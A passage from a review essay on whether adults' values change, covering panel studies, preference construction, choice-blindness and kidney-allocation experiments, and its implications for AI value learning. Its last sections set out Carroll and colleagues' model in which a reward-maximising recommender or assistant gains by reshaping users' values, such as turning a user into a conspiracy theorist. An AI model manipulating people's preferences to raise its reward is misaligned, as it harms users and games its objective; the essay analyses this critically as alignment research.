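| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 Germans, 1990–2016 | self-transcendence, conservation | self-enhancement, openness |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people, 2008–2020 | universalism, self-direction, security; benevolence among the youngest | stimulation, power |
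| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 10,860 Dutch people, 2008–2019 | universalism, hedonism | stimulation, achievement |
| Milfont and colleagues | 3,962 New Zealanders, 2009–2012 | none | all four higher-order groups |

The peace activists come from a study that began in West Germany in 1985, when researchers recruited children and adolescents through teachers, activists and private networks. The 242 people in the analysis were 28 on average in 1999 and 46 at the end, 18 years later. The sample of 1,209 reported in the abstract is probably the number of completed questionnaires, about five per person. On a nine-point scale, their average for conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, or about 0.38 standard deviations. This is 0.21 per decade, three times Lersch's average. Self-transcendence rose by 0.22 points and self-enhancement fell by 0.20. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 in ten years and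 returned to 4.76 by the end, a pattern that fitting a straight line would miss.

People who stay in an unpaid study for decades are unusual, so Smallenbroek and colleagues also used Germany's national household panel. They selected people born between 1966 and 1978 who had lived in West Germany in 1989. These people gave 19,566 sets of answers over 26 years, though only 22 percent of them gave answers spanning the whole period. Conservation rose again, from 3.11 to 3.47 on a four-point scale among people without a degree. But this panel measured conservation with two questions, about the importance of a happy partnership and of having children. People predictably rated these more highly at 45 than at 21, so the rise is little evidence of a change in how much they valued tradition or social order.

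The paper's starting levels are also inconsistent. Self-transcendence is the highest of the four groups of values in its table of averages for 1990, but the lowest in its growth curves. The directions of change are probably safer to use than the levels.

A bigger problem is that the people in each German sample were all born within about twelve years of one another. They grew older together, so the data cannot separate ageing from period effects. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the household panel by Cheung and Lucas, which suggests that this matters. In the surveys from 1990 to 1995, the importance of family peaked at around age 30 and was lower by around 60. In 2004 and 2008, it peaked at the same age and then stayed fairly level. If age alone were responsible, the curve should have looked the same in both sets of surveys.

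Researchers on this side of the debate often cite the share of variation in values that is within people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu put it at about half for most values, and the German figures are similar. This share is easy to misread because it includes fluctuation as well as steady change. Differences in people's steady trends explained only 2.8 to 5.5 percent of the variation among the activists and 1.2 to 2.4 percent in the Dutch panel.

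Leijen and colleagues' data allow a rough correction for fluctuation. In their full sample, scores one year apart correlated at 0.53 on average across the nine values they measured, and scores twelve years apart at 0.44. If values hardly change in one year, fluctuation is the main reason the one-year correlation is below 1. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 then gives 0.83 as an estimate of how strongly people's underlying values correlated over twelve years, so people mostly kept their relative positions, but not perfectly. The true correlation would be lower than 0.83 if some people's values did change in the first year.

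Leijen and colleagues tested whether people kept their own order of priorities by correlating each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. It averaged 0.48 among Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, and 0.64 among Baby Boomers. Temporary fluctuation also lowers these correlations, so they don't reflect lasting change alone. Still, a system that learned a student's priorities and kept using them into her thirties would run a real risk of getting the order wrong.

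That sample included only 106 Millennials, and most of the average change came from them. Stimulation, for example, fell 0.054 points a year faster among them than in the oldest generation, a difference of 0.65 points over twelve years. Leijen and colleagues conclude that adults' values differ mainly between generations, with some change within individuals, mostly young ones. That conclusion is closer to the impressionable years hypothesis than their paper's title might suggest.

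Smallenbroek and Stanciu found change at all ages. In their data, universalism rose by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.2 per decade, at a similar rate in younger and older adults. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year, though mostly among younger people.

### Why the results conflict

The New Zealand study is the hardest to reconcile with the other findings. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that self-transcendence fell within individuals over the three years, with larger falls between 25 and 40 and after 65. The German study and Leijen and colleagues both describe the same study as finding an increase. These accounts may refer to different comparisons. Milfont and colleagues found that older New Zealanders scored higher on self-transcendence than younger ones, so a curve drawn across the ages would rise even if each person's score had fallen.

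If the fall did occur, it may not reflect a change in priorities. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, the scores were plain ratings, and they fell for all four groups of values. Priorities are relative, so they can't all fall at once, and people probably just rated everything lower. Similarly, in the Netherlands, higher unemployment went with lower ratings of every value. The New Zealand surveys ran from 2009 to 2012, shortly after the financial crisis, and over three years one bad year can look like a trend. Centring the scores, by subtracting each person's average rating, would show whether the results still conflict with the German ones.

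Conservation fell in New Zealand and rose among the German activists. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that social order may mean something different to people who grew up protesting against nuclear weapons in a divided country. This is possible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation that nobody has tested.

The two Dutch studies used the same panel, so a difference between countries cannot explain why they disagree. They disagree partly because they measured self-direction with different items. Leijen and colleagues used "independent", "freedom", "self-respect" and "creative", and found that self-direction rose in every generation but the oldest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used "creative" and "wisdom", counted "freedom" under universalism, and found no change in self-direction on average. If people came to value freedom more, the first team would see a rise in self-direction and the second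 a rise in universalism.

Members of both teams later worked together on an agreed set of items. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) split the 2008 respondents into ten random groups and mapped which items people tended to rate alike. "Freedom" grouped with the universalism items in all ten, which supports Smallenbroek and Stanciu's choice. But the recommended self-direction scale still consists of "creative" and "wisdom", and its Cronbach's alpha is only 0.18. Alpha measures how closely a scale's items go together, with a maximum of 1. The team also warns that the scale leaves out freedom and independence. Finding no change on it is therefore weak evidence that people's wish to run their own lives stayed the same.

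The disagreement about achievement has a similar explanation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included "social recognition" in achievement, which fell. Leijen and colleagues measured power with that item alone, and power also fell. Their achievement scores, which excluded the item, did not change. People may simply have come to care less about recognition. This could also explain why power fell among Dutch Millennials but rose among the young adults whom Vecchione and colleagues followed with Schwartz's portraits.

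The samples differ as well. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who started. Smallenbroek and Stanciu suspect that people with strong social values are more likely to stay in a panel, so they included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered fully at least once. This gave them many more people but an average of only 3.1 observations per person. Their data also end before the pandemic. Leijen and colleagues' last survey was in 2020, so some of the rise in security they found could be a response to COVID-19.

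None of this settles the main question, whether the differences between older and younger Dutch people come from ageing or from generation. The two teams found similar differences between age groups for most values but explained them differently. Leijen and colleagues sorted people into four generations and attributed the differences mostly to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used age at entry alongside ten birth cohorts and attributed them mostly to age. Neither conclusion is a mistake, because the data cannot separate ageing from generation without an outside assumption. The exception is hedonism, which both studies found to be lower in older cohorts, while neither found that people lost interest in pleasure or comfort as they aged.

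### Whether life events cause the change

A trend in panel data does not show that people's roles caused it. Suppose new parents' average score for conservation rises by 0.4 points over three years, while the average for childless people of the same age rises by 0.3. Only the extra 0.1 points could be an effect of parenthood, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They might not have, since people who are already becoming more family-minded are probably more likely to have children.

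This kind of selection is common. Wright, in *Impact of Life Events on Personality Consistency*, used four data sets with 24,491 people and found selection effects for marriage, employment, retirement and volunteering, meaning that people who went through these events already differed from those who did not. That study is about personality traits, but selection affects values too. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study by Bardi and others of English police trainees, who answered questions about their values before training and nine months later. The results suggest that people strengthen the values they already held when they chose the job. A researcher who looked only at serving officers could easily attribute their values entirely to police work.

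Stockard and colleagues came closest to testing whether life events change values. They surveyed 79 Americans, about 45 years old on average at the start, every year for nine years. Many reported difficult events, but these were unrelated to changes in their values, and there was no overall trend. The study surveyed each person more often than most studies do, but it included very few people. With 79 respondents, the standard error of a single average is about 0.11 standard deviations, which is more than people's values change in a decade by Lersch's estimate. The sample was also well educated, with more than half holding a graduate degree. The result counts against large effects of ordinary midlife events, but it cannot rule out small ones.

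The German household panel offers some indirect evidence that values follow roles. Among people without a degree, self-enhancement was falling fastest in 2004, when they were in their early to mid-thirties. Among graduates, it fell fastest from about 2010, when they were in their late thirties. (One passage in the paper states that these slopes do not differ by education, but this contradicts the abstract and the reported slopes.) Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that the fall came later for graduates because longer education delays work, stable relationships and children. We would expect a delay of several years if values follow roles, and ageing alone would not produce it. But graduates also differ from other people in income and type of work, which could affect how much they value success.

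The comparison between men and women gives less support to the idea that roles drive change. Men and women differ in how much paid work they do and in when they have children, so their values should change at different rates. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found similar rates for five of the seven values, with differences only for hedonism and conformity. Men and women may respond to family life in much the same way, or roles may matter less than the theory assumes. To find out, researchers would need to track people's values by time before and after an event, such as the birth of a child, instead of by age, and check that the values were not already changing before it.

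Broćić and Miles, cited by Edelmann and colleagues, estimate that a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with people who have no college degree. This was the largest effect in their study. It is small next to the differences between people, but a change of that size would take almost thirty years at the average pace in Lersch's panels. A few experiences with effects this large could therefore account for much of what looks like slow drift.

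Most of the evidence on more dramatic events has a different weakness. Leijen and colleagues list studies of people before and after an earthquake, a terrorist incident, migration, university and the birth of a child, and note that these studies measured values only twice, so a lasting change and a temporary one look the same. This is a serious gap for migration, because someone may give unusual answers in a stressful first year abroad and return to their old priorities after settling in, or they may go on absorbing the new country's values for decades.

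The pandemic poses a further problem because nearly everyone lived through it. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite several studies that reported changes in values, but researchers cannot compare people who experienced the pandemic with people who did not. They can compare places or occupations that it hit harder with others, compare people's answers with their own earlier trend, or repeat the questions years later. The settled view would explain well a rise in caution in 2020 that reversed when the danger passed, but the case for change in adulthood would be much stronger if caution stayed high among people who had lost relatives or jobs.

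Experiments deal with selection by randomly assigning people either to an exercise meant to strengthen a value, such as writing about why helping others matters, or to an unrelated exercise. Leijen and colleagues describe laboratory studies of this kind as changing values in the short term. Participants who have just praised helpfulness may rate it higher because it is still on their minds, or because they have guessed what the researchers want. An experiment would tell us more about adult development if the groups still differed a year later, in a survey that participants did not connect with the exercise.

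## The view that values are partly made up when people are asked

Both views so far treat a survey as a record of something people already have. On a third view, people make up many of their answers on the spot, from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call this preference construction. Someone could then give opposite answers in 2010 and 2012 even though none of her values had changed, because she had no definite answer in mind either time.

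Kiley and Vaisey found few lasting changes in the panels they analysed, but those panels cannot rule out this view. A person who has no opinion and answers at random would not show a lasting change either.

### People with no opinion

The debate began in 1964 with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% took the same side as two years earlier, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. If a share s had a real opinion and kept it, while the rest answered at random, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65. That gives s = 0.30, so 70% would have had no real opinion.

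Converse tested this most closely on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. If people without opinions answer at random, answers from 1956 should predict those from 1960 as well as answers from 1958 do. They did, almost exactly. Other questions fitted this pattern less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds. He also found that people who had raised a subject themselves during the interviews gave much steadier answers on it, which suggests that the questions were clear enough for anyone who cared.

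One problem with the settled dispositions model is that it also predicts that older answers will be as useful as newer ones. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reexamined the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people can have an attitude and still give different answers over time.

Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, tried to separate the two explanations using 544 items from ten data sets. He sorted people into those who stay on one side of a question, those who go back and forth, and those who switch once and stay switched. On gay marriage, 51 percent stayed on one side, 44 percent went back and forth, and 5 percent switched once. On most items, more people went back and forth than stayed on one side. But even within the same survey, the share who stayed on one side could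 be over 70 percent for one question and under 30 percent for another, so people seem to have opinions about some things and not others.

Kiley's evidence against simple reporting error is that each person's answers vary more in some groups than in others. On the five-point gay marriage question, the average standard deviation of a person's answers was 0.30 among those who held steady and 0.91 among those who went back and forth. But part of that gap comes from how the groups are defined, because someone counts as steady only if all their answers are on the same side, and three such answers can't have a standard deviation above 0.58.

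### People with too many opinions

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers a more flattering explanation. People contradict themselves because they have reasons on both sides of most issues and remember only some of them at any moment. In one example, taken from Jennifer Hochschild's interviews, a man she calls Vincent Sartori couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but people who refused to work made him angry. He had plenty of opinions, and his answer depended on which of them he was thinking about.

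If a woman has six reasons to support a policy and four to oppose it, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first, she would say she supports it 60 percent of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so she would contradict herself nearly half the time even though her reasons haven't changed. In the American data that Zaller and Feldman present, only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer six months apart, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance.

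If reasons come to mind at random, this doesn't matter much for a value learner, because averaging many of her answers would recover the 60–40 split, just as averaging recovers a settled baseline. But a questionnaire can also make some reasons more likely to come to mind than others. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73 percent said so when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Averaging answers to one version of the questionnaire doesn't remove that version's influence, no matter how many answers are included.

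In a later reassessment of the model, Zaller wrote that it explains attitudes on which people follow political leaders but leaves out attitudes that are harder to shape.

### A preference that depends on the question

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that two ways of asking can produce opposite preferences. They paired a bet that probably wins a modest amount with one that might win a large amount. People chose a bet from each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. This is how one student responded:

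| | Chance of winning | Points won | Points lost otherwise | Average result | His last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400 |

He chose B over A, but put a higher price on A. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein showed him how this could lose him points. He agreed to pay 550 points for A, to swap A for B because he preferred B, and to sell B for 401. This left him with no bet, as at the start, and 149 fewer points. She could have repeated this indefinitely. He still thought it would be wrong to cut his price for A below 400, and that doing so would only serve "to make myself look rational".

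In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, but 144 students never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one. The students were also no less sure of the choices that their prices contradicted. The effect weakened when people named a buying price instead of a selling price, but most of them still showed it. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect in Las Vegas. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence.

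The student also chose B all three times and priced A higher all three times. A researcher who repeated only one of the questions would conclude that he had a firm preference, so consistent answers don't prove that people had a preference before anyone asked. An AI system trained on his choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one trained on his prices. Still, the two bets are worth almost the same on average, and he had little reason to have thought about either before. The way a question is asked may have less effect on people's answers when the subject matters to them.

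### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice-blindness experiments test this view on moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse two answers on people's completed paper surveys about broad moral principles and current controversies. When asked about these answers, 69 percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, so more than 31 percent of participants must have missed both.

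This is the most striking evidence that values are partly made up when people are asked, but how often people notice the altered answers depends on the set-up. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of Democrats and Republicans, participants corrected 12 percent of the altered answers in an experiment with a paper form and 41 percent in one with a computer. The researchers suggest that a paper form that rewrites itself is so implausible that people took the answers as evidence of what they thought, while a computer error is easier to believe.

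People also seem to retain some trace of their original view. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, which suggests they still had something to compare them with. Altering the answers didn't change their voting intentions, although it had in an earlier Swedish experiment.

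### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of what this means for AI. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the life years a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognise.

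The researchers analysed the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. They measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who picked patient A in eight of ten presentations would score 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time. They did so least when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the features were evenly split.

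Twenty percent is a higher rate than it seems, because even a person who tossed a coin each time would depart from their usual answer only about 38 percent of the time over ten presentations. The usual answer is whichever came up more often. Someone who departs from it 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Converse's respondents switched sides about 35 percent of the time over two years. The subjects are very different, but that much switching evidently doesn't take years.

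Keswani and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is more than random noise, because people were less consistent on scenarios they found hard and when they took more features into account. But a fixed rule applied with constant noise would also produce more switching in hard cases. In the usual formula for reward models, a patient who scores half a point higher than the other is chosen 62 percent of the time, while one who scores 2 points higher is chosen 88 percent of the time.

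Their other measure, model stability, is meant to detect changes in the rule itself. For each session, they fitted a model to a person's 60 answers, estimating how much weight the person gave each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

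If two models agree on 85 percent of the comparisons and chance alone would give 50 percent, model stability is 0.70. Sixty noisy answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models can disagree even if the person's rule stayed the same. Models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of change, but the correlation was only −0.12.

The researchers split people at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

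| Answers to repeated scenarios | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Stable | 147 | The rule was simple and became simpler |
| Consistent | Unstable | 49 | The rule started more complex and became simpler |
| Inconsistent | Stable | 55 | The rule used many features and changed little |
| Inconsistent | Unstable | 153 | The rule used many features and their weights kept shifting |

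People in the two consistent groups came to rely more on their most important feature. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and taken a shortcut. We can't tell which from their choices, and whether a considered change should count for more is a separate question. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures look more like people answering at random, and they answered faster than the other inconsistent group. Keswani and colleagues also report that these people's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But that correlation was calculated from a running total of shifts, which can only go up, so it is less informative than it looks.

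AI models predicted the unstable people's choices much less accurately. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, but that model did worse than the individually trained models for all four groups.

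Errors also grew with time. The regression in the paper's appendix implies that, for the most unstable group, a model trained on the first session was wrong about 27 percent of the time by the tenth later question and 31 percent by the 240th, compared with about 15 and 17 percent for the most stable group. Most of the unstable group's extra error was therefore present almost from the start, as we would expect if inconsistency were the main problem and drift a smaller one.

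Asking people for their rule may not solve this. Among those who finished all five sessions, the consistent people gave feature ratings that were furthest from the weights the models found. They relied on a few features but reported that more mattered.

We can learn little from the study about change over years, because the five sessions took about eight days on average and two weeks at most. Only 132 people completed all five, and they were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the true inconsistency could be higher. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical decisions about one medical problem.

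Earlier studies of kidney allocation also support this view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) followed fewer than 50 people over ten sessions and found that participants were less consistent on cases where people disagreed with one another. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers had people reason aloud. When asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. These people seem to have been working out their views during the interview. A record of their choices alone would have shown this only as inconsistency.

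### Whether broad values are steadier

Defenders of stable values can reply that this evidence is about bets, policies and individual patients. Someone might waver between two patients while caring about fairness as much as ever. Value questionnaires do seem steadier. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite work in which scores taken six weeks apart correlated at 0.75.

But a value score usually combines several questions, which alone makes it steadier than the answer to a single question. If answers to one question correlate at 0.40 between occasions, the average of four equally good questions with independent errors would correlate at about 0.73. Kiley notes that researchers who believe in stable attitudes make the same point about combining related policy questions. This also doesn't refute the view that people partly construct their answers when asked, since averaging over more questions draws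 on more of a person's reasons.

Comparing single questions is fairer, and the evidence from them is mixed. Party loyalty was far steadier in Converse's data than any policy opinion, so some broad commitments do last, though party loyalty is an attachment to a group rather than a value in Schwartz's sense. The least steady answers were about government and private business, the question Converse considered most ideological. Answers about jobs and school desegregation were steadier. Stability seems to depend on whether people have thought about a subject, and a broad principle can be remote from daily life. Security and care for others come up all the time, so the reply may well be right about them, but comparing a many-item value score with a single choice can't show it.

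### How to separate construction from change

In the most useful study, researchers would ask the same people the same questions twice within a day, again after a month, and again after several years. The hypothetical correlations below illustrate why all three intervals matter.

| Explanation | Same day | One month | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People construct each answer afresh from the same reasons | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
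| People have a baseline, and moods or news shift their answers for days | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| People hold definite answers, which slowly change for good | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

A study with only the five-year gap would find 0.60 in every case. Long panels usually leave a year or more between surveys, so they can't show how much of the fluctuation they find was already present within a single day.

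People might remember their morning answers and repeat them in the afternoon, which would make answers they had made up on the spot look like firm opinions. Hiding the repeats among dozens of similar questions, as Keswani and colleagues did, would help. The study should also include single opinions, single value items and full value scales, so that researchers can compare broad values with narrow choices without giving either the advantage of more questions.

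Researchers cannot distinguish construction from careless reporting by timing alone, because both would give the flat pattern in the table's top row. They would also have to vary the questions at random, for example by asking some people to choose and others to rate, or by changing the preceding question. Answers should stay the same on average across versions if people have a definite answer and report it carelessly, but shift with the version if people construct their answers, as Americans' answers about communist reporters did.

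By the standard formula for separate samples, a study needs roughly 520 people to tell a correlation of 0.60 from one of 0.70. If people dropped out at the rate they did in the kidney study, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,800. They should also keep a separate group who answer for the first time in the final year, because years of repeated questions might lead people to form opinions they otherwise wouldn't have.

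## Four answers to what an AI system should learn when values change

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to introduce a problem that better data would not solve. A panel study might show whether wishes like Alice's new one tend to last, but not whether the new wish should override the old one.

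Researchers have proposed four main answers. The assistant could look for something in Alice that has not changed, do what she wants now, or do what she would want if she had thought it through. Or it could pay less attention to which wish it serves and more to how she came to change her mind.

### Looking for what stays fixed

When Marta turned against her town's cameras, she still valued security as much as before. People who believe in a fixed core of values think most apparent changes in values are like this. Alice may have wanted a good life all along and only changed her mind about how much dieting contributes to one. If so, a value learner only needs to learn the stable value behind her changing wishes to have a fixed target again.

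A more careful version treats people's values about change itself as the core. Most people expect their views on politics or family life to shift, and they wouldn't want a machine to freeze those views. But they may have steadier views about which influences they accept. A woman might be happy for a friend to argue her out of her religion but hate the idea of an advertising algorithm doing the same. A system that learned this about her could treat the rest of her values as open to change.

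Schwartz's finding that the average order of values is similar in most societies gives the view some support. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also treat abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, although they mainly argue that preferences keep changing. But a similar average across countries does not show that each person has a fixed core, and some people in Leijen and colleagues' Dutch panel seem to have reordered their values considerably over twelve years.

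In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann objects that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change away. Suppose a man takes up poetry at fifty. A defender of the fixed core can reply that he always valued pleasure and has found a new source of it, but the same reply would work if he had taken up golf. Making the core more abstract makes it look more stable, but also less useful for deciding what a system should do for him. Ammann adds that people meet situations they have never imagined, and it is hard to believe that they already held, in hidden form, every value they will apply in those situations.

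Defenders can answer that a core only has to rule out some changes, not predict poetry, and that values about change might do this. But people can revise these values too. Someone who joins a strict religious group may stop wanting friends to argue with her, and the system then needs a way to evaluate that change as well.

### A model in which the reward function changes

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to show what is at stake in choosing between a person's earlier and later wishes. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP) has five parts:

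M = (S, Θ, A, T, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world and A the set of actions the system can take. Θ (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state:

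T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the reward for one step, as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. The system's action, aₜ, affects the next θ, and θ affects the reward. A system can therefore raise its reward by doing what the person likes or by changing what the person likes.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For any single θ, a policy is best if it earns the highest expected total reward over all H steps, using that θ to evaluate every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every θ the person could reach. In an unambiguous case, the person's possible selves disagree about some things but share at least one best policy that the system can follow. In an ambiguous case, someone has to decide which self's judgement counts.

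Their main example has two cognitive states and two actions. In his natural state, Bob is not a conspiracy theorist, and a system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a believer. As a believer, he wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is ambiguous.

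Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer him. If we replaced the conspiracy videos with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, and kept every number the same, many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can reverse our intuitions without changing the model, so we may not be able to identify the right answer from the model alone.

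The model's broad definition of θ adds to the difficulty. Because θ includes beliefs, Marta would count as having a different reward function after hearing the news about the burglars, although she had only learned a fact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists learning, reflection and value transformation as separate ways preferences change, and treats preferences as something people derive from their values and reasons. When the values themselves change, the person judges by a different standard, so more information about the world would not show which self is right.

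### Following the person's current values

Following Alice's present wishes respects her as an adult. She is the one who will eat the meal, and her earlier self can no longer be disappointed. A system that always did this would also never hold her to a resolution she had outgrown.

In the model, this answer becomes the real-time reward objective. The system maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ_H₋₁),

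so the person judges each step as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already do something close to this. The usual reward is a click or another sign of engagement, and it comes from the user in whatever frame of mind the user is in at the time.

The objection is that such a system has a reason to change the user. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video scores −100, because the natural Bob judges it. Every later one scores 100, because the believer does. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracies for H steps earns

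−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

Over two steps the total is 0, the same as leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, and over ten it is 800. The best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Even if the first video scored −1,000, influencing him would still score higher than leaving him alone over any horizon longer than eleven steps.

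Alice's assistant could do the same more gently. Carroll and colleagues imagine that during training the assistant learns that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up content with this, though her earlier self might have found it horrifying.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, where the change is certain once the system triggers it and can't be undone. If the system's best long-run average reward is higher after changing the person than without changing them, by any fixed margin, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. Suppose the system could earn 5 points a step from a user as she is and 6 from the user she could become, but loses 200 points in converting her. It makes up that loss after 200 steps with the changed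 user and is ahead from then on.

Shortening the horizon prevents influence that takes a long time to achieve or pay off, but it can also hide the costs of influence. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because users click on it now and lose trust in the recommendations later. A system with a longer horizon would account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

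Someone who thinks the system should learn current values could accept all this and conclude that it should follow changes in a person's values without causing them. That seems reasonable for changes that have nothing to do with the system. Engineers would still need to decide what "current" means, since people in the kidney study contradicted themselves within days. They would also need to separate the changes a system caused from those that would have happened anyway, which is harder, and researchers have only begun to measure how much AI systems influence people.

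### Serving the initial values instead

If a system is likely to tamper with a person's later values, engineers might prefer to fix its target at the start. This is the initial reward objective:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ₀).

The only difference is that every step is now evaluated according to θ₀, the person's initial cognitive state. On one interpretation of common practice, training a reward model once and then optimising against it for a long time comes close to this.

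If Bob is in his natural state when engineers learn his reward function, each conspiracy video scores −100, even if he would come to enjoy it. The system therefore leaves him alone, which is what most people would want. But if he already believes in conspiracies when they learn it, each video always scores 100. If he later drifts back to his natural state and wants no more of them, the best policy is to convert him again, because the system still uses the reward function from when he was a believer.

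Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It preserves good and bad starting values equally. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that maximised his initial rewards would encourage this thinking, though he might have come to question it without the chatbot.

Fresh feedback, the natural fix for an outdated reward model, may fail here. By the time engineers retrain the system and ask Bob what he wants, the system has kept him a believer, so he sincerely asks for more.

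Serving a person's initial values can also drive them away from those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which young Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because young Derek would have approved. The −10 could be any lower number, so there is no limit to how miserable this objective could make someone. Derek's case is less clear than Charlie's, because young Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, but a friend would probably let him stop.

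### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward and initial reward. The table shows the results of each for Bob, starting in his natural state, which follow from the numbers above. The horizon is at least three steps for every objective except myopic reward.

| Objective | How it scores the system | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
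| Real-time reward | The person judges each step as they are at that step | Converted | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end judges every step | Converted | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges every step | Left alone | Locks in starting values; can make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the system judge each step | Left alone | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course, and can still push people off it |
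| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's values evolve | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
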